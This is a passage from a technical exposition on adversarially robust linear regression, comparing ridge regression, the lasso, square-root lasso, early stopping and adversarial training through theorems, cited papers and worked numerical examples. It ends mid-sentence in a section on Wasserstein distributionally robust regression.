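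Dohmatob and Scetbon simulated this kind of data, also with 10,000 features, and found that least squares became fragile as it approached the true coefficients when b was at most 1. To judge which case is realistic, they used published measurements for a regression on transformed images, which put b at about 0.04 for handwritten digits and 0.16 for pictures of clothing, both in the fragile range. However, the calculation applies to attacks on the transformed features, and an adversary who changes pixels may not be able to produce the worst such shift.

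The dependence on Σ also makes the robust coefficients harder to estimate. Without noise, least squares recovers β₀ exactly once there are enough observations, but the robust coefficients also depend on Σ, which a finite sample only approximates. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* proves that the worst-case average squared error of any estimator of these coefficients is at least of order m/n, even when the outcomes contain no noise. The paper recommends estimating β₀ and Σ by standard methods and then applying the formula for β. The adversarial risk of the resulting estimate approaches the minimum when n is large enough compared with m.

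### Ridge regression on training data

So far, the analysis has assumed a known standard risk. Ridge regression on training data uses only the training error, which the minimum-norm interpolator reduces to zero. Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues compared that interpolator with ridge regression in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021). The usual argument for a penalty is that it stops the model from fitting noise, so they removed the noise to test whether the penalty still helped.

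They used isotropic normal features, a true coefficient vector β₀ of length 1, n = 1,000 observations, up to about six times as many features as observations, and an ℓ2 attack with δ = 0.4. The attack could only shift inputs at right angles to β₀. Such a shift leaves the true outcome unchanged, so the true coefficients have zero adversarial risk, and any adversarial risk in the fitted model must come from error in the estimated coefficients.

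A positive penalty lowered the adversarial risk even without noise. Donhauser and colleagues derived the exact limit of this risk for large samples, and their simulations matched it closely. With five features per observation, the limit is 1.05 for the interpolator and 0.98 for the best ridge regression. Predicting zero gives a risk of 1, so the interpolator does worse than ignoring the inputs, and the best ridge regression does only slightly better.

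The formula also explains the result. Without noise or an attack, the interpolator is the best of all ridge regressions, so a small penalty λ raises the standard risk only in proportion to λ², while it reduces the coefficients in proportion to λ. For a small enough λ, the reduction in the coefficients has the larger effect. The same reasoning explained why noise makes shrinkage worthwhile. It applies here because the interpolator's standard risk is 0.80 rather than zero, and signal that the regression has missed is as useful to the adversary as noise.

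The restriction on the attack isn't essential. If the adversary may shift inputs in any direction, the same limits give an adversarial risk of 1.09 for the interpolator and 0.99 for the best ridge regression, which has λ of about 13. The value from the lower bound, λ = δ² = 0.16, gives 1.08, hardly better than no penalty. The factor-of-two guarantee assumes that the analyst minimises the standard risk plus the penalty. Ridge regression uses the training error in place of the standard risk, and here the training error is near zero while the standard risk is 0.80. With many features per observation, the analyst therefore needs another way to choose λ, such as applying the exact formula to held-out data for several values and keeping the one with the lowest adversarial risk.

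### Stopping early

Donhauser and colleagues also found that neural networks trained on cleaned images of ones and threes were more robust if training stopped before convergence. For linear regression, early stopping has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty.

Let t be the number of gradient descent steps times the step size. With unlimited data, a start from zero and very small steps on half the squared error, the fitted coefficient along a principal direction with variance s is, after time t,

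(1 − e^(−st)) times the true coefficient.

Gradient flow started at zero and stopped at time t keeps a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the least-squares coefficient in a direction with variance s, so it learns high-variance directions first. Ridge regression with λ = 1/t keeps the fraction st/(1 + st). Both fractions are close to 1 when st is large and close to st when it is small. They differ more in between, and at st = 1 they are 0.63 and 0.50. Stopping at time 1/δ² is therefore similar to using a ridge penalty of δ². In the noiseless isotropic example with δ = 0.5, early stopping gives c = 0.98 and an adversarial risk of 0.256, which is closer to the optimum of 0.25 than ridge regression's 0.33.

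In *Robust Linear Regression: Gradient-descent, Early-stopping, and Beyond* (2023), Scetbon and Dohmatob show that early stopping achieves an adversarial risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible for ℓ2 attacks, but that its risk can be arbitrarily far from the optimum for Mahalanobis attacks. A Mahalanobis attack limits the weighted Euclidean length of the shift, so the adversary can move the input further in some directions than in others.

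For example, suppose two features have variance 1 and no correlation, the true coefficients are 1 and 0.1, and there is no noise. The adversary can shift the first feature by up to 0.1 or the second by up to 10, or divide the budget between them. Because the features have equal variances, gradient descent learns both coefficients at the same relative speed and can only produce multiples of (1, 0.1). The best of these has an adversarial risk of 0.91. Using only the first feature, which gradient descent cannot do here, gives a risk of 0.036.

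The remedy is to transform the data to suit the attack. If we divide each feature by the largest shift the adversary can apply to it, the attack becomes an ordinary ℓ2 attack with budget 1. The variances become 100 and 0.01, so gradient descent learns the vulnerable feature 10,000 times more slowly than the other. Stopping at t = 1 gives an adversarial risk of 0.036. Rescaling the features is equivalent to using a separate learning rate for each one in the original units. *Robust Linear Regression* proves that transforming the data works for every Mahalanobis attack and, under some conditions, for other attacks.

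### Other norms

A suitable transformation can be hard to find for a general norm. For these cases *Robust Linear Regression* offers an estimator whose adversarial risk, with unlimited data, is at most 1.1124 times the optimum for any norm. A short calculation arrives at the same constant. Instead of the lower bound, minimise the upper bound, which is the same as minimising

√R + δ‖β‖.

For normal residuals, the upper bound is at most 2/(1 + κ) ≈ 1.1124 times the adversarial risk. The argument that gave the factor of two for the lower bound now gives a factor of 1.1124. The noiseless isotropic example shows that this factor is tight. At δ = 1, every c between 0 and 1 gives the same value of √R + δ‖β‖, so the method may return c = 1, whose adversarial risk of 1.00 is 1.1124 times the optimum of 0.899.

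Dohmatob and Scetbon describe when a penalty is unnecessary. For isotropic features, they multiply the attack norm of the true coefficients β₀ by their dual norm and divide by ‖β₀‖₂². This ratio is at least 1. When it is small, the better of two models, β₀ and zero, is within a constant factor of the optimum. The ratio is always 1 for ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, it is 1 when all nonzero coefficients have the same absolute value, but it can be large when there are a few large coefficients and many small ones.

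Their example of the second kind has true coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With a million features, the ratio is about 9. If there is no noise and the ℓ∞ adversary's budget is δ = 0.07, the adversarial risk is 1.01 for the true coefficients and 1.64 for predicting zero. Keeping the 40 largest coefficients and setting the rest to zero lowers the risk to 0.19, because the small coefficients make up most of the ℓ1 norm but carry under 2% of the signal's variance. A penalty on the ℓ1 norm removes the small coefficients first. A ridge penalty would not do this, because it shrinks all of these coefficients by the same factor.

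### Gradient descent on attacked inputs

Training against the attack, instead of adding a penalty, also shrinks the coefficients. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) tracks the coefficients during such training. At each step, stochastic gradient descent draws a new case, applies the worst ℓ2 shift for the current coefficients, and adjusts them to reduce the resulting error. With many normally distributed features, the random fluctuations largely cancel and the risk follows a predictable curve.

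On this curve, training behaves like ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both change over time. The formula for the exact λ above gives the penalty at each moment when evaluated at the current coefficients instead of the optimal ones. The learning rate is the chosen rate multiplied by 1 + κδ‖β‖₂/√R.

For β₀ of length 1, σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, starting from coefficients of length 0.01 gives an initial penalty of about 56, because small coefficients and large residuals make the penalty strong. The penalty weakens during training and, with a very small learning rate, settles at 0.93. This value corresponds to c = 0.52, the most robust model in the noisy example. The effective learning rate rises by about 18% during training. Sabelli proves more generally that if the ratio of ‖β‖₂ to √R converges, the coefficients approach a ridge solution.

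Choosing the learning rate takes more care under attack than in ordinary regression. Without noise or attacks, every residual is zero at the true coefficients, so the steps shrink as the estimates approach them, and any constant learning rate below a fixed threshold brings the estimates steadily closer. Under attack, individual cases still have errors at the best coefficients, even without noise in the outcomes, and each new case pushes the estimates away again. Sabelli shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the optimum, because the largest safe rate falls to zero there. Progress is fastest at half the largest safe rate, but calculating that rate requires the true coefficients and the distribution of the features, which the analyst does not know.

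## Training on worst-case inputs

Sabelli's analysis draws a new case at every step, as if data were unlimited. An analyst with a fixed training set of n observations can only attack the same n inputs again and again. Adversarial training chooses the coefficients that minimise the average squared error on the training set when every input receives its own worst shift. By the exact formula for the worst squared error, the quantity to minimise is

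(1/n) Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + δ‖β‖)²

where eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ is the residual of training observation i and δ is now the training budget, which may differ from the budget of a later attack. We call this average the adversarial training error.

### A convex problem

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a poor solution, whereas adversarial training of a neural network may get stuck in one.

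For linear regression, the average worst-case squared error is convex in β. Each residual eᵢ is a linear function of β plus a constant, so |eᵢ| is convex. The norm ‖β‖ is convex by the triangle inequality, so the sum |eᵢ| + δ‖β‖ is convex, and it is never negative. Squaring is convex and increasing for non-negative numbers, so the squared sum is also convex, and so is its average over observations.

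Multiplying out the squares shows how this differs from adding a separate penalty:

training error + 2δ‖β‖ · (mean of |eᵢ|) + δ²‖β‖²

Ridge regression and the lasso add a penalty that depends only on the coefficients. In the adversarial training loss, the middle term multiplies the coefficient norm by the mean absolute residual, so it penalizes large coefficients heavily when the fit is poor and less as the fit improves.

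The middle term also has two kinds of corner, where its slope changes suddenly, and minimisers often lie at corners. One kind occurs at β = 0, so a finite budget can make every coefficient exactly zero. The other occurs where a residual is zero, so adversarial training can fit an outcome exactly even when δ is positive. The lasso has corners only where coefficients are zero, and ridge regression has none.

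### One observation

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the effect of the corners with a single observation, y = 1, whose input x has Euclidean length 1. Under an ℓ2 attack the best coefficients are a multiple cx of the input, because any other component would lengthen β without changing the prediction. The adversarial training error is then

(|1 − c| + δ|c|)².

For c between 0 and 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 − (1 − δ)c, which is a straight line. If δ is below 1, the line falls, so the best choice is c = 1 and the model fits the outcome exactly. If δ is above 1, the line rises and the best choice is c = 0. If δ = 1, every c from 0 to 1 is equally good. Ridge regression gives c = 1/(1 + λ), which approaches 1 only as λ tends to 0 and never reaches 0.

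| Budget δ | c from adversarial training | c from ridge regression with λ = δ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 |

The jump occurs where the budget equals the length of the input. With a budget at least that large, the adversary can move the input to zero and erase all the information in it.

### When training fits every outcome exactly

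With several observations, the jump splits into two thresholds. The lower one exists when there are more features than observations and X has full row rank, meaning that no training input is a weighted sum of the others. Many coefficient vectors then fit the training data exactly. Their adversarial training error is δ²‖β‖², where the norm is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attack and ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack, so the minimum-norm interpolator β̂ has the lowest error among them.

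Ribeiro and colleagues prove that β̂ is also at least as good as every inexact fit precisely when δ is at most

δ̄ = 1/(n · max |aᵢ|).

The numbers aᵢ, one per observation, solve the dual problem of the interpolator:

maximise aᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀa‖ₐ ≤ 1

where ‖·‖ₐ is the attack norm, the one that limits the shift. The maximum equals ‖β̂‖, and |aᵢ| is the rate at which the smallest possible norm falls when the model is allowed to miss outcome i. Missing it by a small amount h adds h/n to the mean absolute residual and reduces δ‖β‖ by δ|aᵢ|h. This is worthwhile only if δ|aᵢ| exceeds 1/n, which gives the threshold.

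Ribeiro and colleagues use subgradients, a generalisation of slopes to functions with corners. One half of the theorem also has a more elementary proof. For any β with residuals e,

aᵀe = aᵀy − (Xᵀa)ᵀβ ≥ ‖β̂‖ − ‖β‖,

because Hölder's inequality limits (Xᵀa)ᵀβ to ‖β‖. On the other hand, aᵀe is at most max |aᵢ| times the sum of the |eᵢ|. If δ ≤ δ̄, combining the two and multiplying by δ gives

δ‖β̂‖ ≤ δ‖β‖ + (1/n) Σᵢ |eᵢ|.

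The right side is the average of |eᵢ| + δ‖β‖, which cannot exceed its root mean square. Squaring both sides shows that the adversarial training error of β̂ is no larger than that of β. (If the dual problem has several solutions, the threshold uses the one with the smallest max |aᵢ|.)

For an ℓ2 attack, a equals (XXᵀ)⁻¹y divided by ‖β̂‖₂, so finding it only requires solving a system of linear equations. Ribeiro and colleagues also bound nδ̄ without solving the dual problem. For ℓ2 attacks, nδ̄ lies between the smallest singular value of X and √m times the largest. With 60 observations of 200 isotropic normal features, this puts δ̄ between about 0.11 and 5.2, a range too wide to be very useful.

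*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* proposed a simpler threshold, the smallest nonzero entry of X in absolute value, but it is wrong in general. For the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) with outcomes 1 and −1, this threshold is 1. The minimum-norm interpolator is (3, −2, 0). At δ = 0.5, which is below this threshold, its adversarial training error is 0.25 · 13 = 3.25, while the zero vector's error is only 1. The threshold computed from the dual problem is 0.23.

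Ribeiro and colleagues tested the correct threshold, δ̄, on simulated data with n = 60 observations and m = 200 isotropic normal features, repeating the experiment five times. As they reduced the perturbation budget, the training error of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the calculated δ̄, while the training error of ridge regression and the lasso approached zero gradually as the regularization parameter λ fell.

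If the signal and the noise are equally strong, the ℓ2 threshold in this simulation should be about 0.5, or 4% of the length of a typical input. As more features are added, the threshold should level off near 5% of that length. Training against shifts of 1% of the input's length therefore gives the minimum-norm interpolator, which gradient descent from zero also finds without any adversary.

### When training ignores the inputs

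The upper threshold applies for any number of features. The zero vector minimises the adversarial training error exactly when

δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ₐ / ‖y‖₁.

To see why, move from zero a small distance t in a direction v. To first order, the adversarial training error changes by

(2t/n) · (δ‖y‖₁‖v‖ − (Xᵀy)ᵀv).

Over directions v with ‖v‖ = 1, the largest value of (Xᵀy)ᵀv is ‖Xᵀy‖ₐ. If δ‖y‖₁ is at least that large, the objective does not decrease in any direction from zero, so by convexity zero is a global minimizer.

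An adversary can remove the linear relation between the features and the outcome by shifting each input by an amount equal to the ratio above. Let c now stand for the vector Xᵀy/‖y‖₁, whose size is that ratio. Subtracting c from every input with a positive outcome and adding it to every input with a negative one changes Xᵀy by −Xᵀy, which makes it zero.

For a single observation, both thresholds equal the attack norm of the input, so the two jumps in the first example coincide. With unlimited data from isotropic normal features, the upper threshold for ℓ2 attacks equals the budget given earlier, beyond which no linear model does better than predicting zero.

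### Between the thresholds

To see what happens between the two thresholds, suppose the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the outcomes are 1 and 3, and the attack is ℓ2. The lower threshold is then 0.53 and the upper one is 0.79. The table lists only the first two coefficients because the third is always zero.

| Budget δ | Adversarial training | Ridge regression with λ = δ² |
|---|---|---|
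| 0.5 | (1, 3) | (0.67, 2.00) |
| 0.6 | (1, 2.56) | (0.58, 1.74) |
| 0.7 | (1, 1.97) | (0.51, 1.52) |
| 0.75 | (0.48, 1.00) | (0.47, 1.41) |
| 0.8 | (0, 0) | (0.44, 1.32) |

Ridge regression shrinks both coefficients by the same factor. As δ increases, adversarial training first stops fitting the larger outcome exactly, which accounts for most of the norm, and continues to fit the smaller one exactly until δ is well above 0.7.

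Adversarial training matches ridge regression or the lasso more closely when no residual is zero. In the simplest case every outcome is positive, the analyst has centred the features but not the outcomes, and no prediction exceeds its outcome. All residuals are then positive. Their mean is the average outcome ȳ, whatever the coefficients, because the centred features average to zero. The adversarial training error becomes

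training error + 2δȳ‖β‖ + δ²‖β‖²,

so the middle term is now an ordinary penalty. For an ℓ∞ attack, the solution β̂ is also the lasso solution with λ = 2δȳ + 2δ²‖β̂‖₁. For an ℓ2 attack, a nonzero β̂ is the ridge solution with λ = δ² + δȳ/‖β̂‖₂. Both values of λ depend on the solution, so there is no simple formula that converts δ into λ in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this case, which is that ‖β̂‖ is no larger than the smallest ratio yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖ₐ in the training set.

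Their more general theorem allows residuals of both signs, provided that none is zero and that the inputs with positive residuals have the same sum as those with negative residuals. The mean absolute residual then replaces ȳ. This balance is rarely exact, but Ribeiro and colleagues argue that it holds approximately in large samples if the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. However, they treat the signs of the residuals as unrelated to the features. Once training has shrunk the coefficients, part of the signal remains in the residuals, so their signs depend on the features.

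When the features and noise are jointly normal, the conclusion holds for a different reason. With many observations per feature, the mean absolute residual is about 0.80 times the square root of the training error. The adversarial training error then depends only on the training error and the parameter norm, so the parameters that minimise it have the smallest training error possible for their norm. Ridge and lasso solutions have the same property.

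The match is close on the diabetes data. With 442 patients and 10 variables, no exact fit exists, and both kinds of training approach ordinary least squares as δ tends to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues traced the regularisation paths, which show how each coefficient changes with δ or λ. Plotted against the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients, the paths of the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable, and both methods set some coefficients to exactly zero. The paths continued to match beyond the range in which the positive-residual condition holds.

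The coefficient paths for ℓ2 adversarial training also resembled those of ridge regression, except under strong attacks. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, all ten coefficients collapsed to zero at a perturbation budget of about 0.32, while the ridge coefficients decayed slowly.

### The best training budget

Ribeiro and colleagues trained models with different perturbation budgets and measured their error under a fixed attack. The training budget that gave the lowest error did not always match the attack's budget.

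The lower threshold helps to explain this. In the noise-free example of Donhauser and colleagues, with five features per observation and an attack budget of 0.4, the threshold is about 0.6. Training with δ = 0.4 would therefore return the minimum-norm interpolator. Some shrinkage helps in that example, but adversarial training applies none until δ is about 1.5 times the attack budget.

The cause is the same as for the ridge penalty λ = δ², which also relied on a training error near zero. As with that penalty, the analyst should choose the training budget using held-out data.

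### A bound on the robustness gap

Ribeiro and colleagues define the robustness gap as the difference between the roots of the adversarial and standard risks. For the minimum-norm interpolator and an attack with budget δ_test, they prove

√(adversarial risk) − √R ≤ (δ_test/δ̄) · √(adversarial training error at budget δ̄).

The paper presents this proposition as a formal version of the intuition that training with a larger budget makes a model more robust. But the interpolator has no training residuals, so the last root is δ̄‖β̂‖. The threshold δ̄ then cancels, leaving δ_test‖β̂‖ on the right side, which is the general bound that holds for any coefficients. The proposition restates that bound in terms of quantities the analyst can compute from the training data.

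A different inequality in the paper's appendix does connect the threshold to robustness:

δ̄‖β̂‖ ≤ mean of |yᵢ|

The dual problem gives ‖β̂‖ = aᵀy, which is at most max |aᵢ| times the sum of the |yᵢ|. The robustness gap is therefore at most δ_test/δ̄ times the mean absolute outcome. If the threshold δ̄ is ten times the test budget δ_test, an attack can raise the root mean squared error by at most a tenth of the mean absolute outcome. By a similar argument, ‖β̂‖ can exceed the norm of the true coefficients by at most the mean absolute noise divided by δ̄.

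These bounds assume that the training and test attacks use the same norm. If training uses ℓ2 attacks and the adversary uses an ℓ∞ attack, the right side of the proposition gains a factor of √m, because the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients can be as large as √m times their ℓ2 norm. This factor is realistic for isotropic features, because the interpolator's ℓ1 norm then comes close to this limit.

### Solving the problem with repeated ridge regressions

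General-purpose convex solvers are accurate for adversarial training but become slow with many features. The usual method for neural networks alternates between perturbing the inputs adversarially and taking a gradient step. It also works for linear models, but corners in the objective make it converge slowly. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) replaces the problem with a sequence of weighted ridge regressions.

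The method relies on an identity for non-negative numbers b₀, …, b_m:

(b₀ + … + b_m)² = min Σⱼ bⱼ²/ηⱼ, with the minimum over positive weights ηⱼ that add up to 1.

The best weights are proportional to the numbers bⱼ. (If some bⱼ is zero, the minimum is a limit in which its weight goes to zero.) For an ℓ∞ attack, the numbers for observation i are |eᵢ| and δ|β₁|, …, δ|β_m|, which add up to Sᵢ = |eᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁. With the weights held fixed, what remains is a sum of squared residuals and squared coefficients, as in ridge regression. The algorithm repeats two steps:

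1. Find the coefficients that minimise Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ² + Σⱼ gⱼβⱼ², starting with all weights equal to 1.
2. Set wᵢ = Sᵢ/|eᵢ| and gⱼ = δ(S₁ + … + Sₙ)/|βⱼ|, using the new coefficients.

The printed formulas omit δ in some places; the weights above follow from the identity. Observations with small residuals receive large weights, which push their residuals towards zero, and small coefficients receive large penalties. For an ℓ2 attack, all coefficients receive the same penalty, δ(S₁ + … + Sₙ)/‖β‖₂.

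In the example with one observation, the first step gives c = 0.5. Each later step multiplies the ratio c/(1 − c) by 1/δ. At δ = 0.5, the ratio doubles at each step, so c rises from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89 and approaches 1. At δ = 2, the ratio halves at each step and c approaches 0. Convergence is slow if δ is close to 1.

Residuals and coefficients that reach zero would cause division by zero, so Ribeiro and colleagues add a tiny constant to the formulas. An exact ridge step takes on the order of m²n + m³ operations, or n²m + n³ in an equivalent form that is faster when there are more features than observations. When there are many of both, they recommend solving each ridge problem approximately with the conjugate gradient method, since the weights are about to change anyway.

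On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, the new solver converged in less than five minutes, whereas the general-purpose package CVXPY had not converged after a day.

Linear classifiers can be trained with a different method, which adds a variable for the size of the norm and so removes the corners from the function to be minimised. After k steps, the guaranteed error of this method is of order 1/k, or 1/k² with acceleration, compared with 1/√k for the usual gradient method. Making the guaranteed error 100 times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many steps, or 10 times as many with acceleration, compared with 10,000 times as many for the usual method.

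They also compared ℓ∞ adversarial training with the lasso on seven regression datasets, with test inputs attacked at δ = 0.2. Adversarial training had a higher R² on all seven. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains, and it is negative if the model does worse than predicting the mean. The difference was largest for predicting the age of abalone, where adversarial training scored 0.18 and the lasso −0.37, and smallest for diamond prices, where they scored 0.64 and 0.61. On the diabetes data, the scores were 0.20 and 0.04. However, cross-validation had chosen the lasso penalty for accuracy on unaltered data. Since the two methods have nearly the same paths on the diabetes data, a larger lasso penalty might close much of the gap there.

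### Sparse principal components

Principal component analysis normally produces directions that each involve every variable, which makes them hard to interpret when there are tens of thousands of variables. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial training to obtain directions with few nonzero entries.

Their method keeps two versions of each direction: v, which reconstructs the data, and β, which compresses them. For each observation x, an adversary may change the compressed value βᵀx by up to δ‖β‖₁. The part of the worst-case reconstruction error that depends on β is then

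(|vᵀx − βᵀx| + δ‖β‖₁)².

This is the objective of ℓ∞ adversarial training, with the projection vᵀx as the outcome. The algorithm alternates between solving one such regression per direction with the reweighted ridge solver and updating all the directions v together. Both thresholds also apply here. For example, β is zero once δ reaches ‖XᵀXv‖∞/‖Xv‖₁.

The adversary acts on the compressed values because an attack on the inputs would affect all directions, so the first few directions would depend on how many the analyst asked for. With a single direction, the two kinds of attack are equivalent.

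Vävinggren and colleagues set δ to the upper threshold times √(log m / n). They tested the method on the wheat data, which has 55,067 genetic markers, by fitting 25 directions to 80% of the lines and reconstructing the rest. In ten random splits, the reconstruction error was about the same as for ordinary and sparse principal component analysis, and the directions had fewer nonzero entries. The competing sparse methods used default or rule-of-thumb settings, so better tuning might narrow the difference. Each regression is convex but the problem as a whole is not, so the algorithm may not find the best solution.

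## Lasso and its relatives against attacks on every feature

The damage from an ℓ∞ attack depends on the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients, which can grow even when ridge regression keeps their ℓ2 norm small. The lasso, the square-root lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training all penalise the ℓ1 norm, which stops the damage from growing without limit as the number of features rises. With the square-root lasso and adversarial training, the analyst can set the regularisation strength without knowing how noisy the outcomes are.

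### Matching the penalty to the attack

Ribeiro and Schön compared these penalties on data in which a few hidden factors determine the m features. They used 100 training observations, divided the inputs by √m to keep their typical Euclidean length constant, and ran each setting six times. The ℓ1 norm of the coefficients kept growing with m under ridge regression, whatever the penalty strength, but fell to zero under the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training once m was large enough. ℓ2 adversarial training behaved like ridge regression for small budgets and gave zero coefficients for large ones, regardless of m.

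They then measured the risk under an ℓ∞ attack with δ = 0.01, and also used 0.01 as the training budget and as λ for ridge regression and the lasso. As m grew, the risk kept increasing for the two ℓ2 methods but not for the lasso or ℓ∞ adversarial training.

The paper gives the growth of the ridge norm as order m, but √m fits its analysis of the minimum-norm solution. The squared norm, which enters the risk, then grows like m.

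The earlier example of weak features that share one signal shows the mechanism. With unlimited data, all coefficients are equal by symmetry, so the methods differ only in the common size of the coefficients. The table uses λ = 0.01 for ridge regression and the lasso, and δ = 0.01 for adversarial training and the attack. Predicting zero has a risk of 1.

| Features m | Ridge: ℓ1 norm | Ridge: risk under attack | Lasso: ℓ1 norm | Lasso: risk under attack | ℓ∞ adversarial training: ℓ1 norm | ℓ∞ adversarial training: risk under attack |
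|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 0.04 | 9.4 | 0.04 | 9.8 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 0.12 | 27 | 0.17 | 31 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1.00 | 50 | 0.90 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 313 | 9.9 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Predicting the outcome fully requires coefficients with an ℓ1 norm of √m. Their lasso penalty, λ√m, grows with m, but they can reduce the squared error by at most the variance of the outcome. The lasso therefore starts to shrink the coefficients as m grows, and sets them all to zero at m = 40,000. Ridge regression does not shrink them any more as m grows, because their squared ℓ2 norm is 1 for any m and the penalty stays at λ.

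At 1,000 features, ridge regression does better than the lasso, so penalizing the right norm does not make up for a badly chosen penalty strength. At 100,000 features, ridge regression's risk is almost ten times that of the other two methods, but they do better only by ignoring the inputs. No linear model can improve on that here, because beyond about 15,700 features the best coefficients under this attack are all zero.

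A ridge penalty that grows with m would also limit the damage in this example. Because the coefficients are equal, m times the squared ℓ2 norm equals the squared ℓ1 norm, and λ = δ²m gives a risk of 1.33 at 100,000 features. When the coefficients differ in size, the two penalties are not interchangeable, because only the lasso sets the small ones to zero.

### Disturbing rows or columns

Statisticians connected penalties to worst-case disturbances before adversarial training became popular. In robust least squares, the analyst assumes that the recorded inputs X are off by an unknown matrix Δ and minimises the largest possible value of

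‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂

over all the matrices Δ in some set. The set determines the penalty.

El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) limited the size of the whole matrix, measured as the root of the sum of its squared entries. If that size is at most ρ and only the inputs are uncertain, the worst case is

‖e‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂

where e is the list of training residuals. The penalty is on the ℓ2 norm, and any solution with nonzero residuals and coefficients is also a ridge solution for some λ. (They also let the outcomes vary, which replaces ‖β‖₂ with √(‖β‖₂² + 1).)

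Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) limited each column of Δ separately. A column holds the errors in one feature across all observations, for example the errors in every patient's blood pressure. If each column ζⱼ has Euclidean length at most c, the triangle inequality gives

‖e − Σⱼ βⱼζⱼ‖₂ ≤ ‖e‖₂ + c‖β‖₁.

The adversary can reach this limit by making every column parallel to e, with the sign that increases the error. Dividing by √n turns ‖e‖₂ into the root of the mean squared training error, and the result is the objective of the square-root lasso with λ = c/√n:

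√((1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ²) + λ‖β‖₁

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* does not divide by √n, so its column limit equals the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues state the same equality even though they divide by √n, so their equality is missing a factor of √n.

Each row of Δ holds the errors in all the features of one observation. If the attack norm of each row is at most δ, the adversary can choose the worst shift for each observation independently, and the largest sum of squared residuals is n times the adversarial training error. Taking the square root of this sum does not change which coefficients minimize it, so bounding the rows gives the same coefficients as adversarial training.

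An ℓ∞ attack that changes every entry by at most δ changes each column by at most √n·δ in Euclidean norm, so it is a permitted column disturbance when λ = δ. A column disturbance can also change a few observations by more than δ and the rest by less. With λ = δ, the square-root lasso therefore guards against a larger set of disturbances than the ℓ∞ attacks.

### Both sides of the bound on training data

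Write T for the training error. Applied to the training data, the two-sided bound is

T + δ²‖β‖₁² ≤ adversarial training error ≤ (√T + δ‖β‖₁)².

The right side is the square of the square-root lasso objective with λ = δ. Square-root lasso therefore minimises the upper bound, adversarial training minimises the exact value, and least squares with a penalty on the squared ℓ1 norm minimises the lower bound. When the standard risk was known, the lower bound led to the factor-of-two guarantee for ridge regression. When training error replaces the standard risk, the guarantee covers only attacks on the training data.

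All three methods are close relatives of the lasso. Setting the slope of each objective to zero gives the lasso penalty that has the same solution, provided the training error is not zero:

| Method | Lasso penalty λ with the same solution |
|---|---|
| Squared ℓ1 penalty | 2δ²‖β̂‖₁ |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | between 0.80 and 1.25 times 2δ√T |
| Square-root lasso | 2δ√T |

Here β̂ and T are the values at the solution. The row for adversarial training holds approximately when features and noise are jointly normal and there are many observations per feature, because the mean absolute residual is then about κ√T with κ = √(2/π). The exact multiple is (κ + ρ)/(1 + κρ), where ρ = δ‖β̂‖₁/√T. It is 0.80 when the adversary can change predictions by much less than the typical residual, and 1.25 when it can change them by much more.

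In this setting, adversarial training is therefore nearly equivalent to the square-root lasso with the same δ. The two differ more when some observations have much larger residuals than others, because the column adversary can concentrate its perturbation on those observations.

### Observations that share a budget

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, place both methods in one family. They start from distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the average loss under the worst distribution within a distance δ of the training data. They measure this distance with the Wasserstein distance of order k. To compute it, one rearranges the probability mass of one distribution into the other so that the average k-th power of the distance moved is as small as possible, then takes the k-th root of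 that average. Only the features may change, not the outcomes.

Stefansson and colleagues prove that for k of at least 2 the worst-case average squared error equals

max (1/n) Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖)²

where the maximum is over all non-negative t₁, …, tₙ whose k-th powers average at most δᵏ. Each observation has its own attack budget tᵢ, and the adversary decides how to divide a common budget among them. The paper writes p for the order, but the order is unrelated to the norm that limits each shift.

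For k = ∞, no tᵢ may exceed δ, so every observation gets the full δ, as in adversarial training. For k = 2, only the average of tᵢ² is limited. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is then largest when tᵢ = δ|eᵢ|/√T, which is proportional to the size of the residual. The worst-case mean squared error is (√T + δ‖β‖)², and minimizing it for an ℓ∞ attack gives the square-root lasso. For k between 2 and ∞, observations with larger residuals also get larger perturbations, but the differences are less pronounced.

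Suppose two observations have residuals 1 and 3, and δ and ‖β‖ are both 1. The training error without an attack is 5, and the lower bound is 6.

| Order k | Budget for residual 1 | Budget for residual 3 | Worst-case training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (square-root lasso) | 0.45 | 1.34 | 10.47 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 10.13 |
| ∞ (adversarial training) | 1 | 1 | 10.00 |

The family stops at k = 2 because the worst case is infinite for lower orders. To see this, let the adversary move a small fraction w of the probability mass by a distance of δ/w^(1/k), which uses up the whole budget. The moved mass adds about

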